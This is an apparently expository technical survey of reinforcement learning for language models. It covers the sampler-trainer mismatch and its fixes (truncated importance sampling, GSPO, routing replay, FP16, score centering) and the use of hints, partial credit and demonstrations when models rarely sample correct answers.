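$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[w(y)\,f(y)\right]$$

Each rollout gets a weight $w(y)$, the importance ratio, which makes up for how much too often or too rarely the sampler writes it. Since the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so is the ratio:

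$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \log w(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose an answer has 10,000 tokens, and each token's log-ratio has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard deviation of the summed error is $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, so the whole-answer ratio is typically off by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. If the standard deviation per token is 0.05, that of the sum is 5, and the ratio is typically off by a factor of about 150.

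The exact correction is right on average, but a few rollouts with enormous weights then dominate the update, which makes it useless in practice. If the log-ratio follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, it takes roughly $e^{s^2}$ weighted rollouts to provide as much information as one on-policy rollout. That is about 3 rollouts for $s = 1$, but 72 billion for $s = 5$.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer more

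In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This reduces the computation needed to run a large model. But if the router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding error can change which one it picks, and the token then passes through different weights.

Ma and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in both a sampler and a trainer. About 10% of the routers' choices differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the programs was about 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary dense model.

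For small errors, the KL divergence is about half the mean squared error in the log-ratio. These figures therefore correspond to errors of roughly 0.055 and 0.036 per token, so the 0.05 in the example is realistic. Actual errors are less evenly spread, though, with most tokens matching closely and a few differing greatly. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that routing differences greatly increase the number of extreme cases.

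The mismatch also grows faster in these models. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, measured it as the standard deviation of the token ratios. Over the same number of updates, it rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in a mixture-of-experts model, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a dense one.

### Truncated importance sampling

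Truncated importance sampling (TIS) corrects each token separately and caps its ratio, often at a value between 2 and 5. This prevents any single token from dominating the update but makes the correction inexact.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain why correcting tokens separately can work. If each token's ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ and the $\delta_t$ are small enough, then:

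$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

The approximation drops all products of two or more errors, so it fails when the total error is large, as in the 0.05 example. It was still good enough in their experiments on a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. With one update per batch, plain policy gradient with the truncated correction was the most stable method they tried, and removing the correction made training collapse quickly.

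In other tests, TIS only delayed the collapse. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100%. In one software framework, GRPO peaked at 73% and then collapsed. Adding TIS raised the peak to 82%, but training still collapsed afterward.

A stricter method also discards any answer whose total mismatch is too large. In the VeXact experiments, combining this method with TIS came close to the zero-mismatch run. But discarding answers wastes rollouts, and developers without a zero-mismatch run for comparison have to choose the thresholds by trial and error.

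Yu and colleagues instead set the cap at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the trainer assigns to the token. With $\lambda = 1$, the cap is 1.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1.01 for one with probability 0.99. The cap is lower for more probable tokens because a large ratio is much more unusual for them. Their method had the best average score on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

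### One ratio for the whole answer

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) changes GRPO's clipping. Instead of a separate ratio for each token, it uses the geometric mean over the whole answer:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

If the logarithms of 10,000 token ratios add up to 5, the product of the ratios is about 150, but $s$ is only $e^{0.0005}$, or about 1.0005. The clipping limits are therefore also close to 1. Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.0004, so this answer would have no further effect on the update if its advantage were positive.

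Both policies in this ratio come from the trainer, so GSPO directly addresses staleness, including the roughly 10% of experts that change after each update, but not the sampler's rounding errors. It seems to help with those too. In Ma and colleagues' runs with eight updates per batch, GRPO crashed at step 120 with a best average of 48.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, while GSPO didn't crash and reached 66.8%.

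GSPO may help mostly because its clipping drops whole answers whose probability has changed too much since they were sampled, rather than because of the importance ratio itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with a version that kept the clipping but left out the importance weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. GSPO clips about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO does.

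Zheng and colleagues argued that GRPO fundamentally misapplies token-level ratios. Five months later, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, which shares many of the same authors, defended the ratios as a good approximation when the mismatch and staleness are small.

### Routing replay

In R3, a version of routing replay by Ma and colleagues, the sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each expert gets, so the router can continue to learn. R3 halved the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer to 0.00075, close to the level of the dense model.

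The results below are for one update per batch. The scores are the best averages over the four benchmarks, and no run lasted longer than 180 steps.

| Starting model | Method | Best average | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | GRPO | 62.2% | Step 60 |
| After SFT | GRPO + TIS | 66.2% | Step 105 |
| After SFT | GRPO + R3 | 71.8% | None |
| Base model | GRPO | 61.7% | Step 105 |
| Base model | GRPO + TIS | 69.2% | None |
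| Base model | GRPO + R3 | 70.7% | None |

Adding TIS to R3 gave no clear benefit. R3 also prevented a crash on software engineering tasks and raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 31.8% to 38.6%.

The later paper by Zheng and colleagues contradicts part of this. With one update per batch, R3 reduced the mismatch but didn't improve performance, and without importance sampling the run still failed rapidly. They suggest that their own sampler, which used 8-bit numbers, was a harder test, and that Ma and colleagues' runs were too short to reveal the problem. Replay also has the drawback of training the model with experts that its own router might not have chosen. When they made several updates per batch, however, stable training required both replay and clipping.

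Replay needn't slow training much. Ma and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 3%. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system of the same name, reports that R3 added 32% to the time per step in veRL, a widely used framework, but only 1.9% in Relax. R3 cut the mismatch by about 38% in both systems, though the reward curve was the same with and without it.

### FP16 in place of BF16

Qi and colleagues propose a much simpler change, which is to train in FP16 instead of BF16. Most developers use BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range but has only 7 bits for the digits of a number. FP16, an older format, has 10. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16 is eight times as precise.

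The drawback of FP16 is its narrow range. It can't represent numbers above about 66,000, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. Training software has long handled small gradients by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number. Range also matters less in post-training, because pre-training has already settled the size of the model's weights.

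Using FP16 for both sampling and training made the mismatch for whole answers about 24 times smaller. On the 1,460 solvable problems, training accuracy reached about 99%, even with plain importance-weighted policy gradient. In BF16, the only correction that avoided collapse was discarding whole answers with large ratios, but learning was slow and accuracy stopped at 95%. The differences between algorithms almost disappeared in FP16. Training in FP16 was also more stable for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a model derived from Llama.

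Another test supports the explanation. With training still in BF16, sampling in 32-bit precision also made the run stable, but it was nearly three times slower.

### Learning-rate decay

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the same number format and made the updates smaller by lowering the learning rate. Their Qwen3-4B run collapsed around step 300 at the usual rate of 10⁻⁶. At a tenth of that rate, the mismatch stayed low, but learning was slow.

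They therefore lower the learning rate only when training is likely to become unstable. In their runs, the average answer suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. Their rule halves the learning rate at regular intervals, each about 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge, until the rate reaches a tenth of its original value. This prevented collapse and raised peak accuracy in both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-weight models. The factor of 1.8 comes from experience with these models and may not suit others.

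### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin look for the part of the update that makes a small mismatch grow. The "score" of a token is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, the direction that makes it more likely. If $R$ is the reward or advantage and $\bar{s}$ is the average score over the sampler's choices at one point in the text, the average update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\bar{s}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}_\mu(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

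When the sampler and trainer match, $\bar{s}$ is zero, because raising some probabilities must lower others. When they differ, the drift remains even if the reward carries no information. Suppose every answer earns 1 point, and the trainer gives a token a probability of 60% while the sampler gives it 62%. The average push on that token's logit is $0.62 - 0.60 = +0.02$, so training makes the token more likely even though it earns no more than any other. The sampler then receives the new weights, rounds them in the same way, and may again give the token a higher probability than the trainer does.

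GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which reduces this drift but doesn't eliminate it. The average advantage is zero over the whole group, but not at each point within an answer. It is positive after a promising start and negative after a mistake.

Score centering subtracts $\bar{s}$ from every score. Computing $\bar{s}$ exactly requires storing the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary, which takes about 20 terabytes for a large batch. Storing probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens worked just as well and added less than 1% to training time.

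Marek and Ryabinin tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B by progressively reducing the sampler's numerical precision. With an 8-bit sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When they also stored the sampler's memory of earlier tokens in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. In the lowest-precision setting, score centering reached 30%, TIS 12% and every other method less than 5%.

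This is good evidence that drift causes collapse, but score centering outperformed TIS only under a deliberately severe mismatch. It is also less effective against staleness. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with importance sampling.

### Precision, optimization or credit?

By 2026 researchers disagreed about the root cause. Qi and colleagues call the mismatch fundamentally a problem of numerical precision. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) argues that differences in low-level code and in how work is divided among chips contribute just as much. Zhang and colleagues call the mismatch an optimization problem because smaller updates suppress it, and they report that changing the precision did not prevent collapse in their tests.

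Dong and colleagues blame token-level credit, meaning how much each token counts in the update. They started from a GSPO run in which the mismatch did not grow abnormally and changed the weight of tokens with a probability below 10%. Raising the weight by 20% made the mismatch grow, as did lowering it, but random changes that averaged out to zero did not. They also found that stricter token-level clipping, which developers use to stabilize training, made the mismatch grow faster in a mixture-of-experts model.

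These accounts mostly explain different stages of the same process. Rounding and differences in code create the initial mismatch, biased updates enlarge it, and the learning rate affects how fast it grows. The VeXact runs show that removing the initial mismatch can be enough to prevent collapse. But precision can't be the whole explanation, because Dong and colleagues changed only the token weights and the mismatch still grew. Researchers still dispute whether FP16 is enough in practice, which may depend on the model and the length of the run.

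Run length could also explain other conflicting reports. Marek and Ryabinin note that one group found 8-bit sampling stable with only a token-level correction, while Microsoft AI saw runs diverge in BF16 despite efforts to minimize the mismatch. If drift accumulates, a mild mismatch would take longer to make a run diverge.

### Would demonstrations help?

These remedies change the number format, the software, the size of the updates or the weight of each token. None of them uses demonstrations, and they work the same way whether or not the model has been through SFT.

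SFT hardly suffers from this problem, even though its data may come from an entirely different model. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this to the demonstrations staying fixed, so training settles on the best fit to them. Once reinforcement learning begins, that protection is lost, because the sampler changes with every update and the error can compound.

Ma and colleagues' results don't suggest that starting from an SFT model makes reinforcement learning more stable. Plain GRPO crashed at step 60 after SFT and at step 105 from the base model. These were single runs, and the researchers weren't testing the effect of SFT, so the earlier crash doesn't show that SFT harms stability. The 30-billion-parameter runs in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* also started from a model trained on demonstrations, and they collapsed without importance sampling. Three versions of a smaller model,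 each trained on demonstrations from a different teacher, reached similar scores after reinforcement learning with a stable method.

Demonstrations might still help indirectly, because a model with a good SFT start may need less reinforcement learning, which gives the mismatch less time to grow. For example, a 50-step stage would have finished before any of the crashes that Ma and colleagues report. This is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

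## What happens when the model never samples a correct answer?

If every rollout for a problem fails, the model learns nothing about that problem from a reward based only on the final answer. It may still learn to solve the problem by training on easier ones. Otherwise it needs outside help, such as partial credit, hints or full demonstrations. Demonstrations address this kind of instability more directly than the other four.

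### The chance of a useful group

If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a GRPO group of $N$ rollouts contains at least one success with probability:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Success chance per rollout | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 64 | Rollouts for an even chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | about 690 |
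| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | about 6,900 |

If each sampled answer has a 0.001 chance of being correct, a run that samples 8 answers on each of ten visits to the problem has only about an 8% chance of ever producing a correct one.

Giving more weight to rare successes doesn't help when the model never samples a correct answer. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the weight of each correct rollout by the group's success rate, so that hard problems count for more. They show that a problem's average update still shrinks in proportion to $1-(1-p)^N$, the probability that at least one of $N$ rollouts is correct, because a group with no correct rollouts has nothing to reweight.

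Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models for producing one exact movie quote. Qwen2-7B produced the quote 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, did not produce the quote once in 10,000 samples before or after training. Clay and colleagues then fine-tuned the same four models on a mixture of quotes, a fifth of which were the target. The fine-tuned models started at 8% to 43%, and all passed 92% after reinforcement learning.

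### Why long solutions are hard to find

Suppose a solution has $H$ steps, the policy gets each one right with probability $q$, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then $q^H$, and the first correct answer takes $1/q^H$ rollouts on average. With $q = 0.5$, that is about a thousand rollouts for 10 steps, a million for 20 and a billion for 30.

In real reasoning, a mistake doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because the model can go back and correct it. But under the same formula, modest progress on single steps can have a large effect. Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of completing 20 steps from one in a million to 12%.

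### Sharpening or new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only "sharpens" it, raising the probability of correct answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original can't solve even in hundreds of attempts.

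For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions that other groups had trained by RL alone. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. When $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate for one problem is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ samples are all wrong.

The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as $k$ grew. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although those runs started from instruction-tuned models. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark and followed both measures during the run:

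| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Five other algorithms gave similar results. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy recovered only a little of the lost coverage, so entropy collapse explains only part of the drop.

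At large $k$, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for 4 of 6.

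*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics. The researchers took 29 problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. Much of the gain from training came from better formatting, though longer training also improved the reasoning modestly.

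This is good evidence that short runs on small models mostly sharpen, but it doesn't establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. The 450 updates in the table used about 460,000 rollouts, less than half a percent of the number Reflection used for Beam. The distinction also depends on how many samples one draws. Training that raised the accuracy of each step from 50% to 90% would only sharpen familiar skills, but a 20-step problem would go from practically unsolvable in 256 attempts to almost certainly solvable.

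### Does longer training help?

In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia offered one reply, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They argued that sharpening is typical of subjects the base model already knows well, and that long training can extend its reasoning elsewhere. They kept GRPO stable for longer with DAPO's clipping and prompt filtering, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1, so this was not RL alone.

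*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, retested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first ProRL model solved 96% of questions in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model even at the largest number of attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

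Over all 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that its starting model did solve. The starting model had solved 2,563 of the questions, so there were far more to lose than to gain. ProRL lost about 7% of those 2,563 and gained about 6% of the other 841. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. The retest supports the view that long training adds some abilities and loses others.

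Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, with SFT and with DAPO's reinforcement learning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, reinforcement learning solved 41% with one attempt and SFT solved 36%. With 256 attempts, SFT solved 67%, the base model 63%, and reinforcement learning 55%. SFT maintained or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations beat its base model at every number of attempts $k$. Demonstrations can evidently introduce methods that the base model rarely or never samples.

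### Partial credit

In August 2026 Clay and colleagues argued that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. They repeated the movie-quote task with a "dense" reward, which gives partial credit based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn the model's answer into the quote. Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the original reward.

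They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME 2025 problem. A judge model gave credit for five intermediate steps, with larger rewards for later ones. The success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, but only to 10.2% when the reward was for the final answer alone. Some of the new solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviors with "vanishing support in the base model". Their results show that partial credit can make a very hard problem learnable, but "vanishing" is too strong for the AIME case, because a model with a 3.9% success rate produces at least one correct answer in more than a quarter of groups of 8 samples. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model to avoid the right answer, training with the dense reward increased its partial credit but left its success rate at 0%.

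The dense reward also required the correct solution to the one problem in the test, because its five steps came from that solution. The judge's list of steps therefore contained much of the information that a demonstration would have given the model directly. Developers rarely have such a list for every problem, and a flawed list gives the policy more errors to exploit.

### Starting from a partial solution

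Developers can also use a demonstration as a hint, giving the model the first part of a solution and letting it write the rest. This places the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself, with fewer steps left to get right. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025) prove in *UFT* that hints can reduce the number of attempts needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the solution.

They treat a problem as a tree. Each point offers $B$ choices, and every path ends after $H$ choices at one of $B^H$ leaves. Only the leaf determines the reward, and a correct leaf earns at least $\Delta$ more than any other. Their first result concerns learning without hints. For any algorithm there is a tree with $K$ correct leaves on which reaching a 50% success rate takes at least this many attempts:

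$$\frac{B^H}{4K}$$

To see why, suppose that one leaf, chosen at random, is correct. A failed attempt rules out one leaf but gives no information about which of the others is correct. Even a learner that never tries the same leaf twice has only a one-in-four chance of finding the correct one after trying a quarter of them.

With hints, the number of attempts is at most of the order of:

$$B\,\frac{H^5(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

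This result assumes that the learner has a correct demonstration of the problem and that every hint length, from no hint to the whole solution, is equally likely. It also assumes that the policy, unlike a neural network, has a separate adjustable score for each choice at each point, and that the learner tries all $B$ choices at every point it passes. The KL penalty must be small, and at the end the learner must test every version of the policy and keep the best.

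In a tree with ten steps, two choices at each step and one correct path, random guessing succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. A learner given the first nine correct choices has to guess only the last, which takes about two attempts. If one success is enough to learn that choice, the learner can then start from eight given choices, and again only one is new. Working back to the root this way takes about 20 attempts.

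The actual proof uses hints of random length and doesn't need this order. It starts from an exact formula for the gap between the best possible average reward $V^*$ and that of the current policy, $V^\pi$:

$$V^* - V^\pi = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\left[Q^\pi(s_h^*, a_h^*) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_h^*)\,Q^\pi(s_h^*, a)\right]$$

Here $s_h^*$ is a point on the demonstrated path and $a_h^*$ is the correct choice there. $Q^\pi$ is the average reward for making a given choice and then following the current policy. The sum covers only the $H$ points on the demonstrated path, not the exponentially many others. A random hint starts the learner at each of these points with probability $1/(H+1)$, so the learner practices all of them regularly.

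After $T$ rounds of practice, the average error at each point is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by $H+1$ because each point is practiced only occasionally. Adding $H$ such errors gives a total of order $H^2/\sqrt{T}$. Bringing this below a fixed fraction of $\Delta$ takes about $H^4/\Delta^2$ rounds, ignoring logarithms. Each round tries about $BH$ leaves, which gives the factor of $H^5$ in the total number of leaves tried.

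The theorem's constants are large. With ten choices per point, $\Delta = 0.9$ and a policy that starts with no preferences, the detailed version guarantees success within about 460 billion attempts for a 10-step problem, which is worse than the minimum of 2.5 billion without hints. For 20 steps, the guarantee is about 7 trillion attempts, against a minimum of 25 billion billion. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the number of attempts grows, but much less useful for predicting how many a real run will need. The minimum also assumes a learner with no idea which leaves are promising, whereas a pre-trained model has a very good idea on many problems.

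### Hints and demonstrations in practice

Liu and colleagues tested a method, also called UFT, that gradually shortens the hints to nothing while training the model to imitate them. Prefix-RFT and several other methods also start rollouts from part of a demonstration. The earlier method R³ uses hints without imitation. The table gives average accuracy over nine test sets of mathematics, number puzzles and logic.

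| Model | RL alone | SFT, then RL | R³ | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

Demonstrations helped the two models that learned little or nothing from RL alone. They didn't help Qwen2.5-3B, which could already sample enough correct answers. A separate SFT stage made that model much worse.

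This suggests saving demonstrations for problems that the model can't solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They picked ten problems that it rarely solved and ten that were slightly too hard for it, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to those 20. They then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to suit its current level. They repeated this cycle three times.

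The new training method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model had failed a benchmark problem in all 256 attempts. The new method made 226 of these solvable, but the trained models failed 38 problems that the base models could solve. For Qwen3-8B, however, plain reinforcement learning had the higher pass@256 on two of the three benchmarks. The new method also changed both the demonstrations and the choice of problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

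### Practicing on easier problems

Training on easier problems requires no demonstrations, and it can make single steps accurate enough for the model to sample a correct long solution. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models with RL alone on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, including some whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. They learned solutions that split the work evenly before those that required a long chain of dependent steps.

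Developers can also build harder problems out of easier ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. After training on such pairs, a 4-billion-weight model scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. A 30-billion-weight model improved from 58% to 78%. A wrong first answer usually makes the second wrong too, so the final reward also carries some information about the intermediate step.

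Training on easier problems doesn't always help with harder ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of algebra problems. When SFT had included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the demonstrations included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved isolated mathematical skills, but that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. Easier problems are most promising when the hard problem mainly requires more of the same steps. If it requires an idea that none of the easier problems teach, a demonstration may be the quickest way to supply it.

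### Instructions that direct exploration

Adding randomness to the choice of tokens rarely produces a new idea, because most random changes lead to nonsense or to the same solution in different words. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) instead vary the model's approach by adding a general instruction to the prompt, such as to look for symmetry in the problem. In each group of eight rollouts, five get different instructions and three get none. The model also learns to imitate its own correct answers without the instruction, because users won't supply one.

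The instructions raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.0% relative to DAPO, but brought no improvement with Qwen3-4B. They hadn't increased the larger model's pass@256 before training, so reinforcement learning had no new successes to learn from. Developers can therefore check with little compute whether a set of instructions is likely to help, by measuring pass@k with and without it before starting a full training run.

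## How are demonstrations mixed into reinforcement learning?

Mixed-policy training uses demonstrations and the model's own rollouts in a single stage. Developers can put an expert's answer into the GRPO group, add an SFT loss to the reinforcement learning loss, switch between the two losses, start rollouts partway through a solution, or reward the model for matching an expert's steps. In tests on mathematics, all of these methods have beaten reinforcement learning without demonstrations, and several also kept entropy higher. But the simplest ways of adding demonstrations often didn't help, and one made entropy collapse faster, so much of the research studies how strongly each token of a demonstration should affect the update.

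### Precedents in games and robotics

In 2017 Todd Hester and colleagues at DeepMind introduced deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which they tested on Atari video games. Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the player then picks the action with the highest prediction. The new method trained first on a small amount of human play. It then kept those demonstrations in memory permanently, next to the player's own experience, with an extra loss:

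$$J_E = \max_a\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the human's action, and $\ell$ is zero for $a_E$ and a fixed margin for every other action. The loss reaches zero only when the network values the human's action above every other action by at least the margin. Without this loss, the network could give a high value to an action that no demonstration contained, and nothing in the demonstrations would correct the mistake. The method started ahead of a strong version of deep Q-learning in 41 of 42 games, and that version needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. In 14 games the method beat the best human demonstration.

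DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, also combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, then trained with reinforcement learning that included a penalty for moving away from the imitating policy. Random play in StarCraft almost never produces a sensible strategy, so the human games gave the system one to start from.

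Two other precedents are close to the methods now used for language models. Rajeswaran and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot hand with a policy gradient that included a demonstration term, and they reduced the term's weight as training went on. In 2018 Salimans and Chen at OpenAI taught a system to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. They started it near the end of the recorded game and moved the starting point earlier as it learned to finish from there.

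### Expert answers inside the GRPO group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which replaces one of the eight rollouts in a GRPO group with a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1. If the model's own seven rollouts all fail, the demonstration gets an advantage of about +2.65, so the model can still learn from the problem.

The demonstration matters less as the model improves. If three of the seven rollouts succeed, its advantage is +1. If six succeed it is +0.38, and if all seven do, it is zero. (Yan and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, so in their runs the demonstration's advantage starts at 0.875.)

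The objective has one sum for the demonstration and one for the model's own rollouts:

$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\sum_{t} f(u_t)\,A_{\text{demo}} + \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \min\left(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right)\right]$$

In the first sum, $u_t$ is an importance ratio, the trained model's probability for a token divided by the expert's. The second sum is GRPO's usual clipped term, and $Z$ is the total number of tokens. The expert's probabilities are hard to obtain, partly because DeepSeek-R1 tokenizes text differently, so LUFFY sets them all to 1, which makes $u_t$ equal to the trained model's own probability.

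With no adjustment, meaning $f(u) = u$, this choice loses much of the benefit of demonstrations. The derivative of $u$ is $u$ times the derivative of $\log u$, so an expert token with probability 0.01 gets a hundredth of the weight it would get in SFT, and the update mostly reinforces expert tokens that the model already favored. Yan and colleagues found that entropy collapsed much faster than in RL alone, and that average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.4%, slightly below the 45.5% from RL alone.

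Their remedy is a shaping function, which changes the weight on the log-probability gradient from $u$ to $u f'(u)$:

$$f(u) = \frac{u}{u+0.1}, \qquad u f'(u) = \frac{0.1\,u}{(u+0.1)^2}$$

Shaping raises the weight of a token with probability 0.01 from 0.01 to about 0.08, and lowers the weight of a token with probability 0.9 from 0.9 to 0.09. It raised average accuracy to 47.8%, and removing the clipping from the model's own rollouts raised it further to 50.1%. These two changes helped only in combination with demonstrations. When tried separately on RL alone, they lowered accuracy to 42.0% and 44.9%.

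The full method beat reinforcement learning without demonstrations on all four models that Yan and colleagues tried:

| Starting model | Without demonstrations | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.6% | 13.2% |

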